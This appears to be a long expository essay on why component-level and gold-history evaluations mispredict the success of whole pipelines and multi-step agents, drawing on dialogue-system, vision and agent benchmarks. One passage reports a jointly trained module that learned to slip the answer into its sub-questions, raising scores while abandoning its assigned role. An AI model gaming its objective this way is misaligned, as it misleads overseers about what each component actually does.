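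The same problem affects an analysis in *CoCoReviewBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that review scientific papers. A late step in the benchmark's own data pipeline had an error rate of 31.41% when the earlier steps had worked properly and 47.45% when they had not. Some of that 16-point difference may exist because the papers with upstream errors were harder, and only rerunning the same cases with corrected inputs would show how much. Upstream faults still could not have been the main problem, because the cases that had them contained only 15.73% of the late step's errors, and a perfect upstream component could have removed no more than that.

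Some transcription errors also harm downstream results more than others. Shapira and colleagues corrected one kind of word at a time in their noisy transcripts. For summaries and question answering, correcting names usually helped most per word changed, while correcting verbs or adverbs helped little. This may be why *An approach to measuring the performance of Automatic Speech Recognition (ASR) models* (2025) found that a recogniser with fewer wrong words did not always cause fewer errors downstream. The harm depends on the task too. In *PARSA-Bench* (2026), a set of Persian speech tests, transcription errors carried over into translation and reading comprehension but had little effect on multiple-choice reasoning.

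*Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026) points out that when a system works in steps, an error in the last step cannot affect any later ones. Two models that are equally accurate per step can therefore lose different amounts of overall performance, depending on where their errors occur.

These differences can decide a ranking. Suppose half the errors of the earlier tracker, which is wrong on 40% of cases, are minor and lower A's score on the affected cases by 40 points and B's by 26. The other half are serious and lower the scores by 90 and 50. The average losses are still 65 and 38 points. A new tracker that fixes only the minor errors has a 20% error rate, and B wins by 3 points. One that fixes only the serious errors has the same error rate, but A wins by 2.2 points.

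Even e is hard to know when there are several upstream components. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) proves that if any component's mistake spoils the result, the share of spoiled cases is at least the highest single error rate and at most the sum of all the error rates. For example, two components might each be wrong on 20% of cases. If they fail on the same cases, e is 20% and A leads by 0.6 points at the original success rates. If they never fail together, e is 40% and B leads by 5.8 points.

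### Getting round a wrong value

A component that reads only the belief state has to act on whatever the state contains. If it also reads the conversation, it can still book Friday when the user asked for Friday but the state has Saturday. This raises w in the formula and has little effect on g, so the gap shrinks.

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports how often language models get round an error in this way. A model's written reasoning is an intermediate result, and the model still has the original question when it continues from that reasoning. The experimenters corrupted a step of the reasoning and had the models continue. In 21,238 continuations, the models silently bypassed the error 45.3% of the time, corrected it 26.9% of the time and carried it forward 27.8% of the time. A language model classified the continuations, so the distinction between bypassing and correcting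 is rough.

Models carried the error forward more often on harder tasks, in 5–8% of cases on grade-school arithmetic, about 22% on exam questions and 32–44% on a set of harder reasoning problems. Access to the original question seems to help least on hard cases, where a real upstream component is also most likely to make an error.

A component can also make poor use of the raw input it receives. *PCFBench* (Chen, Shu and Ren, 2026) tested models on designing optical fibres with a pattern of tiny holes. The first stage identifies the type of fibre from an image, two more analyse it, and the last proposes a change to the design. The last stage sees the images as well as the earlier stages' conclusions. When the first stage named the wrong type, the last stage still proposed a change in the wrong direction 68.5% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 62.5% with Qwen-VL-Max. The only options were to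 increase or decrease a dimension, so guessing might have done better. The wrong context may have outweighed the images, or these fibres may have been harder.

The ranking did not reverse here either. With correct context from the earlier stages, 78.5% of GPT-4o-mini's proposals were acceptable, compared with 75.5% of Qwen-VL-Max's. With the models' own context, the figures were 65.5% and 62.0%, so the gap was almost the same, at 3.5 percentage points instead of 3.

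Jung and Choi compared their pipeline with a model that takes the recording as input, without a transcript, and is built on nearly the same language model. The direct model's lead grew from 3.7 F1 points on clean speech to 11.2 under the heaviest noise, although the comparison includes only one such model. Warning the language models that the question might contain transcription errors did not help, and it lowered SOLAR's average score by 3.7 points.

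### Training on gold inputs

Training a component only on correct inputs does not prepare it for incorrect ones. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) tested this almost directly in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. Their systems grade arthritis in knee x-rays in two steps. An upstream network estimates ten features that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint, and a downstream network predicts the grade from those ten values alone. They trained the upstream network in the same way for two versions of the system, but trained the downstream network on the radiologists' values in one version and on the upstream network's estimates in the other.

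When the evaluators supplied all ten true values, the version trained on gold values was more accurate. With estimated values the ranking reversed, although the upstream networks were practically identical. The version trained on gold values then had a typical error of 0.435 on a four-grade scale, against 0.418 for the other version.

But the second difference is only 0.017, and the gold-trained version's error varied by more than that across training runs, by 0.024 either way. In a second task, identifying birds, the two versions were nearly equal without true values, with error rates of 24.0% and 24.3%. The evidence is better for the size of the gap than for the reversal, since true values helped the gold-trained version more in both tasks. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) also found that true values generally help gold-trained systems more.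 On a set of skin images, true values even increased the errors of systems that had not been trained with true values.

SimpleTOD's later steps also learned from annotated states, so training on gold inputs probably doesn't explain the difference between it and DAMD. SimpleTOD could fall back on the rest of the conversation, while the knee system had no comparable fallback. Koh and colleagues considered adding a direct path from the x-ray to the grade, but noted that an evaluator who corrects one feature could then no longer isolate its effect, since the network may be reading the same feature from the image.

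A component that has adapted to a flawed upstream component can perform worse when someone fixes the flaws. *Fixes That Fail* (2021) constructs a system that gets worse when an error-free model replaces one of its upstream models, because the old model's output carried information that the downstream model needed.

In *Diagnosis Is Not Prescription*, Yoon and Kim (2026) suspect something similar in customer-service agents, where a module called the router chooses which tool to use next. Supplying the gold choice greatly reduced failures for both language models they tested this way. Adding five examples of corrected mistakes to the router's instructions made two of three models worse. Yoon and Kim propose that the later modules had adapted to the router's usual errors. This is hard to reconcile with the benefit from gold choices, which should have disrupted such an adaptation even more. The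 added examples may instead have made the router choose worse. On either account, the gain from gold choices measured the benefit of a perfect router and did not predict what a partial repair would do.

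## Component scores and task success in sixteen dialogue systems

Takanobu and colleagues checked how well component scores predict the success of a whole system. They assembled 16 dialogue systems from components available in early 2020 and had each system talk to a simulated user about the same 1,000 goals.

In one conversation, the user's goal was to find a moderately priced British restaurant in the centre, book a table there for eight people on Sunday at 16:30, and then find a hotel with parking. Of the 1,000 goals, 328 involved one domain, 549 involved two and 123 involved three. The simulated user had its own language-understanding model, hand-written rules for choosing what to say next, and a stock of sentences for saying it. A conversation succeeded if, within 20 turns, the system gave all the information the user had to ask for and its offers met all the user's constraints.

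Two understanding models, BERT and MILU, each passed their output to a hand-written tracker. Four other trackers (MDBT, SUMBT, TRADE and COMER) skipped the separate understanding step and produced the belief state directly from the conversation. For replies, half of the systems used a policy followed by a generator. The policy was either a set of hand-written rules or GDPL, which was trained with reinforcement learning. The generator either retrieved a random human-written sentence that fitted the chosen action or was SCLSTM, a neural network that writes new sentences. MDRG, HDSA and LaRL each combined the policy and generator in one model.

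The table shows the percentage of successful conversations for 14 of the systems. A dash marks a combination that Takanobu and colleagues did not test.

| Source of the belief state | Rules, retrieval | Rules, SCLSTM | GDPL, retrieval | MDRG | HDSA | LaRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT and rules | 80.9 | 43.0 | 54.1 | 19.2 | 34.3 | 47.7 |
| MILU and rules | 77.6 | – | – | – | – | – |
| SUMBT | 27.8 | – | – | – | 13.7 | 40.4 |
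| TRADE | 22.4 | – | – | – | – | 30.8 |
| MDBT | 18.8 | – | – | – | – | – |
| COMER | 17.3 | – | – | – | – | – |

The other two systems each use a single model for everything. DAMD, which had trailed SimpleTOD on recorded conversations without gold states, succeeded 48.5% of the time, and TSCP succeeded 11.8% of the time. The best system was a traditional pipeline with hand-written rules in the middle.

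### Swapping one component at a time

The fairest comparisons are between systems that differ in one component, where both versions of that component pass on the same kind of information. Each row below compares two such systems. Component scores and success rates are different measures, so subtracting one from the other would not give a gold gap, but we can compare the rankings.

| Components compared | Component measure | Component scores | Success of the full systems |
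|---|---|---|---|
| BERT and MILU | F1 | 86.21 and 83.27 | 80.9 and 77.6 |
| TRADE and SUMBT | Joint goal accuracy | 48.62 and 46.65 | 22.4 and 27.8 |
| COMER and MDBT | Joint goal accuracy | 48.79 and 15.57 | 17.3 and 18.8 |
| SCLSTM and retrieval | BLEU | 51.6 and 33.1 | 43.0 and 80.9 |
| HDSA and LaRL | BLEU | 23.6 and 12.8 | 34.3 and 47.7 |
| HDSA and LaRL | Success with gold states | 68.9 and 79.2 | 34.3 and 47.7 |

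Component scores and full-system success rates give the same ranking only in the first and last rows. The agreement on BERT and MILU is weak, since the 3.3-point difference in success is less than two standard errors. The agreement also disappeared in a later test with thu-coai's *ConvLab-2*, the successor to the software Takanobu and colleagues used. BERT still had the higher F1 score, 84.0 to MILU's 81.9, but the system with BERT succeeded 81.3% of the time and the one with MILU 81.8%.

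The last two rows compare the same pair of models. HDSA has the higher BLEU score, while LaRL has the higher Success score and also does better in the full system. MDRG has the lowest Success score of the three models both on its own (61.0) and in a full system (19.2). thu-coai also published task success rates for four policies tested on their own: 89% for PPO, 58% for GDPL, 56% for MLE and 54% for PG. The order was the same in full systems, where the rates were 71.7%, 38.4%, 35.9% and 31.7%. These are few cases, but component tests seem to predict full-system performance better when they measure task completion than when they measure wording.

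### Errors that count differently in the task

If a reply about a cinema leaves out the phone number the user asked for, it may lose only a few word matches in BLEU, but the user still doesn't have the number. SCLSTM's sentences resembled the clerks' more closely than the retrieved sentences did, yet conversations with SCLSTM took almost twice as many turns on average, 13.38 compared with 6.79 for retrieval.

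Takanobu and colleagues suggest that missing or superfluous values matter more than BLEU. This is plausible, but they report a slot error rate only for SCLSTM (3.10%), not for the retrieval generator. Retrieved sentences may also have been easier for the simulated user to process, because its language model was trained on the same collection of conversations. SCLSTM's output contained placeholders that a later step had to fill, and that step could have introduced errors. The result held up in a later simulation by thu-coai, where SCLSTM again had the higher BLEU score but succeeded 40.2% of the time, against 81.3% for a template-based generator. Neither group tested SCLSTM with people.

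The trackers' results are harder to explain. TRADE's system succeeded less often than SUMBT's, by nearly three standard errors with the hand-written policy and by 9.6 points, or more than four standard errors, with LaRL. COMER predicted the whole dialogue state correctly three times as often as MDBT, but its system did no better.

Takanobu and colleagues blame noisy annotations for the reversal. TRADE's lead of 1.97 points in joint goal accuracy is indeed smaller than the effect of correcting the labels, which lowered its score from 48.62 to 45.60 on MultiWOZ 2.1, according to the results site NLP-progress. But the reversal remained when thu-coai used the corrected version. TRADE's lead was larger there, with 40% of whole states right against SUMBT's 30%, yet the system using TRADE succeeded 20.1% of the time and the one using SUMBT 29.4%.

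Joint goal accuracy counts every wrong value equally, but only some errors make a booking useless. In thu-coai's test, 34.7% of bookings met the user's constraints with TRADE and 62.4% did with SUMBT, although both trackers got 96% of individual slots right. TRADE may have made more mistakes in the details that bookings depend on. The gap may also arise because accuracy was measured on recorded dialogue rather than in conversations with the simulated user.

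### What the belief state left out

With the hand-written policy and retrieval generator, the four direct trackers gave success rates between 17.3% and 27.8%, far below the 80.9% with BERT and the hand-written tracker. The two approaches differ in what they output as well as in accuracy. BERT's output includes what the user is doing, such as asking for a postcode or confirming a time. The direct trackers were trained to produce MultiWOZ belief states, which record only the user's constraints.

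When the user asks for a hotel's postcode, no constraint changes, so the policy receives the same belief state as before. In one simulated conversation, the system with SUMBT and hand-written rules answered this question by thanking the user for using its services, and it said goodbye again when the user repeated the question. SUMBT had also made a tracking error by missing the hotel's price range. But even with a tracker that had 100% joint goal accuracy, the policy would not have received the request for a postcode.

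LaRL takes the user's sentence as input along with the belief state, so it can detect such requests itself. When SUMBT replaced BERT and the hand-written tracker, the success rate fell by 53.1 points with the hand-written policy but by only 7.3 with LaRL. This upstream change reversed the ranking of the two policies, as the hand-written one went from far ahead with the richer input to 12.6 points behind without it.

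Tests on single domains, with 100 goals each, show where LaRL helped:

| Success with SUMBT as tracker | Restaurants | Trains | Attractions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written policy, retrieval | 60 | 93 | 9 |
| LaRL | 60 | 96 | 73 |

Users in these tests look for an attraction and ask for details such as its phone number, but don't book it, so a lost request is especially harmful. This fits Takanobu and colleagues' explanation better than it fits a general difference in quality between the two policies. But access to the sentence isn't enough by itself. HDSA also takes it as input, and with SUMBT it succeeded only 13.7% of the time.

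Replacing the hand-written policy with MDRG, HDSA or LaRL also changes the interface. These models choose an action and write the reply in a single step, without passing an explicit action to a generator, so their scores can't distinguish a bad choice of action from a badly written reply.

Tasks with more domains are also harder, because a system has to succeed in every domain. The best system completed 87% of tasks with one domain, 78% with two and 69% with three, about what we would expect if success in each domain were independent. DAMD's rates fell faster than that, from 65% to 34% to 12%. Its three-domain conversations averaged 18.59 turns, so the limit of 20 turns probably stopped many of them.

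### The same systems with people

Takanobu and colleagues then hired 100 crowd workers to talk with each of five systems. The workers judged whether they had completed the task.

| System | Components | Success with the simulated user, % | Success with people, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| SYSTEM-1 | BERT, hand-written tracker and policy, retrieval | 80.9 | 62 |
| SYSTEM-16 | DAMD | 48.5 | 23 |
| SYSTEM-11 | BERT, hand-written tracker, LaRL | 47.7 | 23 |
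| SYSTEM-13 | SUMBT, LaRL | 40.4 | 14 |
| SYSTEM-6 | SUMBT, hand-written policy, retrieval | 27.8 | 27 |

SYSTEM-1 won both tests by a wide margin. SYSTEM-6 rose from last place in simulation to second with people, because its success rate hardly changed while the other three systems lost more than half of theirs. With only 100 conversations per system, its 4-point lead over SYSTEM-11 and SYSTEM-16 could easily be chance. The reversal between SYSTEM-6 and SYSTEM-13 is better supported. SYSTEM-6 trailed by 12.6 points in simulation but led by 13 points with people, a lead of more than two standard errors.

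This weakens the case for LaRL as a remedy for missing requests. SYSTEM-6 and SYSTEM-13 have the same tracker, and LaRL did better only with the simulated user. Takanobu and colleagues attribute the general drop to people's more varied language. This may have affected LaRL more because it takes the user's words directly as input, but they did not test that.

They also report correlations of 0.46 to 0.72 between simulated and human results for the five systems, and conclude that simulation is useful early in development. Simulation did identify the best system, but it would have been a poor way to choose among the other four.

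The system that does best in simulation doesn't always do best with people either. *The Eighth Dialog System Technology Challenge* (2019) used the same platform. A chain with a BERT understanding model and hand-written rules came first with the simulated user, at 88.80% success, but a system built on the language model GPT-2 came first with people, at 68.32%. *Robust Conversational AI with Grounded Text Generation* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2020) reports that the next two systems, both chains with BERT and hand-written rules, reached 65.81% and 65.09%. The margin is small, but it makes the success of the traditional chain in the sixteen-system study look less general. Gao and colleagues recommend using recorded conversations to track daily progress and testing with people before deployment, since a recording can't show whether a system recovers from its errors.

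### When a better component harms the system

In the sixteen-system study, the other components were not retrained when a new tracker or generator was added. Wu and colleagues show in *Fixes That Fail* that retraining may not solve the problem. They call an improvement self-defeating if an upstream model gets better on its own test but a downstream model gets worse, even after the downstream model is retrained on the improved model's outputs.

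They explain this by dividing the downstream model's error into parts. Let E* be the lowest error that any model could reach from the original data. Let E1 be the lowest error possible with the upstream model's output, E2 the lowest that the chosen type of downstream model can reach with that output, and E the error of the model actually trained. Then

E − E* = (E1 − E*) + (E2 − E1) + (E − E2).

The upstream model's score on its own test is not in this equation, so it can improve while any of the three terms grows. E1 − E* grows if the new output is less accurate on the cases that matter downstream. E2 − E1 grows if the new output requires a more complex downstream model than the chosen type allows, for instance if two classes are separated by a curved boundary and the model is limited to straight ones. E − E2 grows if the downstream model needs more training examples than it has.

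Wu and colleagues found real examples in a system that detects cars and pedestrians with two cameras. Its upstream model estimates disparity, the distance by which an object shifts between the left and right images. Depth equals a constant divided by disparity. A distant object has a small disparity, so a slight error in that estimate can place the object many metres from its true position.

One upstream model was trained to minimise depth error and another to minimise disparity error. The second did better on the component's own measure, average disparity error, scoring 1.21 against 1.28. But switching from the first model to the second lowered average precision for cars, a measure of detection accuracy, from 39.91 to 38.75 with one retrained detector and from 33.64 to 32.78 with another. The second model was more accurate within 20 metres but less accurate beyond that, where most of the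 cars were.

The car results have no error bars and the losses are only about a point, but the comparison with gold input makes them interesting. True disparities raised the first detector's score to 68.06, so a developer would expect large gains from better disparity estimates. But a model that was closer to the truth on average lowered the score, because the average gave too little weight to errors at the distances where the cars were.

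For pedestrians, the evaluation covered only the nearest 20 metres, where the new disparity model was better. One detector's score nevertheless fell from 34.42 to 27.64 with the new model, while the other's barely changed. Wu and colleagues suspected that the detectors had learned from distant pedestrians whose shapes had become noisier. When they trained both detectors only on nearby pedestrians, the new disparity model raised the scores from 30.53 to 34.20 and from 44.10 to 46.14, which is good evidence for their explanation. Still, the first detector's 34.20 was no better than the 34.42 it had reached with the old disparity model and all the training data, so fixing the mismatch did not produce a better system in that case.

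### Pipelines of language models

In *The Decomposition Tax*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) found large losses at interfaces, even though a language model can read almost any text. In their four-stage pipeline, one model solved a mathematics problem in successive calls. The first call listed the quantities and the question, and each later call saw only the previous call's message. They compared this pipeline with a version in which every call could also see the original problem.

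With gemma-3-12B, the pipeline solved 15.0% of 200 competition problems when each call saw only the previous message and 55.5% when each call also saw the problem. A single call that did everything solved 79.5%. Of the 20 models tested in this way, 17 showed a clear loss on these problems. On another set of problems, Bu and colleagues checked whether the extra text alone could explain the improvement by supplying a copy of the problem with nearly all its words blanked out. This did not help any of the three models they tried.

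Much of the loss came from the instruction for the first call. In a three-stage version, gemma-3-12B lost 36.5 points when the first call had to list only the quantities and the question, but 7.0 points when it also had to keep every relationship between the quantities. A list can contain all the right numbers but omit that one is twice another, much as a belief state can contain every constraint but omit that the user wants a postcode.

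Where the repair was made also mattered. In a pipeline that lost information between its second and third calls, including the problem in the third call recovered 23.5 of the 25.0 points that gemma-3-12B had lost. Including it in the second call instead made the result 2.5 points worse. The second call can't help much if its instructions still make it leave out what the third needs. The later repair was better for all seven models on both sets of mathematics problems, but these were fairly small open models, with at most 24 billion parameters. The loss was smaller on one other kind of task, so the figures may not carry over to search or tool use.

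Replacing a model with a stronger one can also make a system perform worse. *TeamTR* (2026) reports an experiment in which an 8-billion-parameter model replaced a 1.5-billion-parameter one in a team of three agents that had been trained together. The team's score on a mathematics competition immediately fell by 18% and then gradually recovered. Aligning the new agent on 500 sample contexts before it joined largely prevented the drop. *MuninAI* (2026) cites a similar result from AstaBench, a benchmark for research agents, where a newer model modestly improved a general-purpose agent but made several specialised agents worse. *MuninAI* attributes the declines to the surrounding software, which developers had tuned to the old model's way of calling tools and formatting answers.

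A stronger model may also fail to help. In the customer-service agents that Yoon and Kim studied, a stronger router left the failure score about the same, even though gold choices at the router had brought a large gain. For all three language models, the examples of corrected mistakes worked better in the first module, which rewrites the user's request, than in the router. The measure was a language model's rating of a single decision, so we don't know how much this would change a whole conversation.

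Upgrades don't usually seem to make a system worse. *IF-MAP* (2026) reports average gains from upgrading one agent at a time in six workflows. Using its method to choose which agent to upgrade gave 1.86 to 2.05 times the gain of choosing one at random. In *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026), using a stronger model to combine the answers of several weaker agents generally improved the result. A better model will probably help, but averages like these can include individual systems that got worse.

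A system can also improve while one of its components gets worse at its own job. *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?* (2026) describes a pipeline in which one module splits a question into smaller ones and another answers them. Training the whole pipeline together raised its accuracy, largely because the first module learned to put the answer into the smaller questions. When an added constraint kept that module to its assigned role, 86% of the gain disappeared. Someone who only wants correct answers may not mind, but the higher score would be a poor reason to reuse the first module with a different answering module.

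## Correct histories and the errors they hide in multi-step agents

In a pipeline, the upstream and downstream components are usually different modules. An agent that works in steps, such as a program that operates a phone or handles a customer's refund, fills both roles, because each action changes the situation it faces next. A test with a gold history, meaning a record of correct earlier steps, removes that dependence.

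### How a gold history resets the agent

Suppose an agent has to set a phone alarm for 6 pm, and a person has recorded the task in six steps: open the clock, tap the alarm tab, tap the plus sign, choose 6, choose pm, and save. In a gold-history test, the evaluator tests each step separately. The agent receives the task, the person's actions so far and the recorded screenshot, and proposes one action. The evaluator compares this with the recorded action, marks it right or wrong, and discards it. At the next step, the agent gets the next recorded screenshot and a history containing the person's action instead of its own.

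Now suppose the agent chooses 7 at the fourth step. The evaluator marks one error, but at the fifth step the screenshot shows 6 and the history lists it as the last choice, so the agent has nothing to correct. It gets the last two steps right and scores five out of six, or 83%. On a real phone, either the agent would see the 7 and change it or the alarm would go off an hour late, but the gold-history score is 83% in both cases.

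Laskar, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Turns Do Not Make Better Agents*, describe this kind of test as a dominant one in practice. They also cite a warning from CONFETTI's developers, whose benchmark tests tool-calling conversational agents, that a gold history may inflate scores on later turns by giving the model correct examples to imitate.

### From step accuracy to task success

If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets all T steps right with probability pᵀ. At 90% per step, that probability is 53% for six steps and 12% for twenty.

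This calculation can work well on recorded tasks. *UItron* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested five phone-operating agents on 109 recorded tasks in popular Chinese apps. The tasks averaged five steps each, 545 in total, and a task counted as a success only if every action matched the recording.

| Agent | Steps correct, % | Step rate to the fifth power, % | Tasks with every step correct, % |
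|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-7B | 75.1 | 23.9 | 22.4 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 77.4 | 27.8 | 29.3 |
| UI-TARS-72B | 80.5 | 33.8 | 32.8 |
| UItron-7B | 82.7 | 38.7 | 40.5 |
| UItron-72B | 84.1 | 42.1 | 47.4 |

The calculation is never off by more than about 5 points, but nothing guarantees such a close match. If an agent with 90% step accuracy got every step wrong in some six-step tasks and made no errors in the rest, it would complete 90% of tasks without a mistake. With the same number of errors spread so that no task contained more than one, it would complete only 40% without a mistake.

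In a live run, the agent also has to continue from its own mistakes. With 7 on the screen and its own wrong choice in the history, it faces a situation the recording never contained, and its 90% accuracy may not hold. Suppose accuracy falls to 50% after the first error and stays there. The agent then gets an average of 81% of its steps right over six steps and 68% over twenty. With a gold history, it would score 90% in both cases.

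The chance of a flawless run is still 53%, however, because the agent stays in the recorded situation until its first error. When one error makes later ones more likely, the agent gets fewer later steps right and is less likely to finish the task after a mistake, but the chance of a first mistake doesn't change.

If the agent repairs half of its errors before they do any harm, only 5% of its steps leave a lasting fault, and its success rate on six-step tasks rises from 53% to 0.95⁶, or about 74%. A gold-history score is the same for an agent that repairs its errors and one that makes them worse.

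### What the imitation-learning bounds assume

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) studied imitation learning, which trains a program to copy an expert from recordings. It showed that, in the worst case, the extra loss from the program's mistakes grows with the square of the task's length. Ross and Bagnell tested remedies on a racing game and on Mario Bros.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result. Let a task have T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let J be the expected total cost. Let ε be the rate at which the learner's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the situations that the expert gets into. Then

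J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε.

This ε is one minus the step accuracy in a gold-history test, provided that the recordings come from the expert. As long as the learner has copied the expert, it is in one of the expert's situations, so its chance of ever departing from the expert's path is at most Tε. After a departure, each of the remaining steps, of which there are at most T, can add up to 1 to the loss, so the bound is T times Tε, or T²ε. It holds even if errors are correlated, and regardless of what the learner does once it is off the path.

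With six steps and ε = 0.1, the bound allows an extra cost of 3.6 out of a possible 6. Real agents may do much better, but Ross and colleagues cite an example by Matti Kääriäinen showing that growth with the square of T can really happen. A model predicts a sequence, and each prediction takes the previous one as input. When the previous input is always correct, it errs at rate ε. When it has to use its own predictions, the expected number of mistakes can reach

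T/2 + 1/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / (4ε).

When each answer in a series of yes-or-no answers follows from the one before, one slip makes every later answer wrong until another slip reverses it. With 50 steps and a 1% error rate at each step, we should expect about 9.4 wrong answers, compared with 0.5 in a gold-history test.

Ross and colleagues also prove a bound that takes recovery into account:

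J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uTε.

Here ε is instead the rate at which the learner disagrees with the expert in the situations that the learner itself reaches. The quantity u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right after it. An expert who finds 7 on the alarm screen needs one more tap, so u is small and the cost grows only in proportion to T. If the wrong action deletes the user's files, u may be as large as T, and then this bound is no better than the other.

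A gold-history test can't supply the ε for this bound, because it never puts the agent in the situations its own errors create. An agent that errs on 10% of steps in recorded situations might err on half the steps in these new ones. To train agents for such situations, Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The learner acts, an expert labels each situation the learner reached with the right action, and the learner trains again on all the examples collected. DAgger outperformed earlier methods in the racing game and in Mario Bros., but it needs an expert who can say what to do after any mistake.

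### Better turns without finished workflows

Laskar and colleagues at Dialpad, a business-communications company, compared the two ways of testing on customer-support agents. They had two copies of GPT-5 play a customer and an agent in 130 workflows, each with a company policy and a set of tools. Two other language models checked the 1,800 resulting conversations, and the researchers kept the 1,027 that both approved.

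They used most of these to fine-tune four small open models: Qwen3 with 4 and 14 billion parameters, and Gemma 3 with 4 and 12 billion. The training set had 5,834 decisions, each with the correct history before it. They held back 84 conversations for testing, which contained 542 decisions (376 replies to the customer and 166 tool calls), with a median of six per conversation.

They scored every model in five ways. Three used the gold history: word overlap between the model's reply and the reference reply, Gemini 2.5 Pro's judgment of whether each decision was acceptable, and a check for tool calls that matched the reference exactly.

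The other two used a replay in which the model kept its own earlier replies, while the customer's lines still came from the recording. The model got the proper result when its tool call matched the reference; otherwise it got an error and could retry up to twice. A workflow counted as complete if the model reached the end with no unresolved tool error. Gemini then judged whether the whole replay had met the customer's goal without breaking the policy.

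The table gives the results before and after fine-tuning. The first four columns are percentages, and the last is the number of completed workflows out of the 77 that required tools.

| Model | Acceptable decisions | Acceptable replies | Acceptable tool calls | Exact tool calls | Workflows completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 29.2 → 50.7 | 32.4 → 61.4 | 21.7 → 26.5 | 3.6 → 13.9 | 0 → 3 |
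| Qwen3, 14 billion | 37.1 → 54.6 | 41.8 → 64.4 | 26.5 → 32.5 | 5.4 → 18.1 | 0 → 8 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 20.1 → 41.1 | 24.7 → 50.8 | 9.6 → 19.3 | 3.0 → 0.0 | 0 → 0 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 27.5 → 44.5 | 33.8 → 56.9 | 13.3 → 16.3 | 1.8 → 1.8 | 0 → 0 |

On average, fine-tuning raised the share of acceptable decisions from 28.5% to 47.7%, and word overlap roughly doubled. But the best model completed only 8 of the 77 workflows, and no model succeeded at any of them in the overall judgment, before or after fine-tuning.

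This changes the verdict on fine-tuning without reversing the rankings. No fine-tuned model completed fewer workflows than its original version. The two fine-tuned models with the most acceptable decisions also completed the most workflows, in the same order, and the other two completed none. A developer using the gold-history scores to pick one of the four would have chosen correctly, but taking 54.6% as a sign that the model was ready for customers would have been a serious mistake.

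Independent errors could explain the gap that Laskar and colleagues attribute to early errors propagating through the conversation. At 54.6% accuracy per decision, independent errors would leave a six-decision conversation flawless 2.6% of the time. The average also hides how poor the tool calls were, since 69% of the decisions were replies, where fine-tuning helped most. Even with a perfect history, the best model made exactly the right call only 18.1% of the time. A workflow needed about two calls, and at that rate both would be exactly right about 3% of the time. The model completed 10.4% of its workflows, probably helped by the retries.

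Errors may well have spread in these conversations, but measuring the effect would require knowing the share of conversations in which every decision was acceptable with the gold history. If that share were also close to zero, the workflows would have failed mainly because they needed several good decisions in a row, and the model's own history would have done little extra harm.

The replay may also have rejected valid tool calls. An agent that looked up a customer by phone number when the reference used an email address would have received an error, even if both led to the same account. The gold-history scores suggest that this matters. Gemini accepted 32.5% of the best model's tool calls, while 18.1% matched the reference exactly. It accepted 19.3% of the smaller Gemma model's calls, though none matched exactly. Gemini may have accepted some invalid calls, but some of the accepted calls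 that didn't match the reference were probably valid.

The overall judgment doesn't correct this, although its instructions allowed other valid paths. Gemini was judging replays in which the unmatched calls had already failed, and the instructions described those calls as invalid. The customer's messages were recorded in advance, so they couldn't object to a mistake. With only 77 workflows, the true success rate could also be as high as about 4% even though the result was zero. These models were clearly far from ready for use, but the exact figures reflect a strict form of replay.

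The training may have contributed to the failures. Every training example came with a correct history, so the models were never trained to continue after their own mistakes. Laskar and colleagues call for training that explicitly targets recovery from errors.

### Recovery on live phones

In the Chinese app tests, agents did better live than on recordings. Zeng and colleagues ran three of their five agents on real Android devices in the cloud, and GPT-4o judged from each complete run whether the agent had finished the task. UI-TARS-1.5-7B's success rate rose from 29.3% on the recordings to 38.9% live, UItron-7B's from 40.5% to 44.4%, and UItron-72B's from 47.4% to 54.1%. The three agents ranked in the same order both ways.

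Zeng and colleagues explain that an agent running live can explore, go back and correct a wrong step, while on a recording a single mismatch fails the whole task. This fits the earlier calculation. If a flawless run on the recording would also succeed on the phone, repairs and other valid routes can only add successes.

The size of the gain is uncertain. Only UI-TARS-1.5-7B was the same model in both tests, since the live UItron agents had an extra stage of reinforcement learning. The live test also had 86 tasks instead of 109, because the researchers dropped tasks with login problems. In the extreme case where UI-TARS-1.5-7B failed all 23 dropped tasks on the recordings, its score on the other 86 would have been about 37%, which would account for most of the difference. GPT-4o may also have marked some failed runs as successful.

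Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence that agents recover. In *How GUI Agents Fail*, they tested eleven models on 169 tasks in ten apps on physical phones, with up to 15 actions per task. They mapped each app's screens and the actions that lead from one to another, then marked the part of the map that made progress towards each task's goal, including alternative routes. They counted a step outside that part as a deviation and repeated steps without progress as a loop.

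The models succeeded in 1,294 of 3,718 runs, and 51.24% of the successful runs contained a deviation or a loop. A test that stopped at the first departure from a reference route would have failed all of those runs. Depending on the model and the instructions, agents got back on course after 56% to 86% of their deviations, and these recoveries took between 1.4 and 2.3 steps on average.

The same runs also suggest that errors lead to more errors. When the agents had detailed instructions, 65% of failed runs contained a loop, compared with 21% of successful ones. In the failed runs with a loop, repeated steps took up 64% of the run. An agent that has tapped an unresponsive button three times may be more likely to tap it again because its history contains those taps. But hard tasks could also cause both the loops and the failures, and these figures aren't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

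A high recovery rate did not guarantee a high success rate. With detailed instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest success rate, 64%, and the lowest recovery rate, 56%. UI-TARS-1.5-7B recovered from 79% of its deviations but succeeded in only 10% of its runs. More than half of its steps were deviations, compared with 12% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had far more to recover from. Recovery rates also don't compare skill fairly, because a strong agent may deviate only in situations that are hard to recover from.

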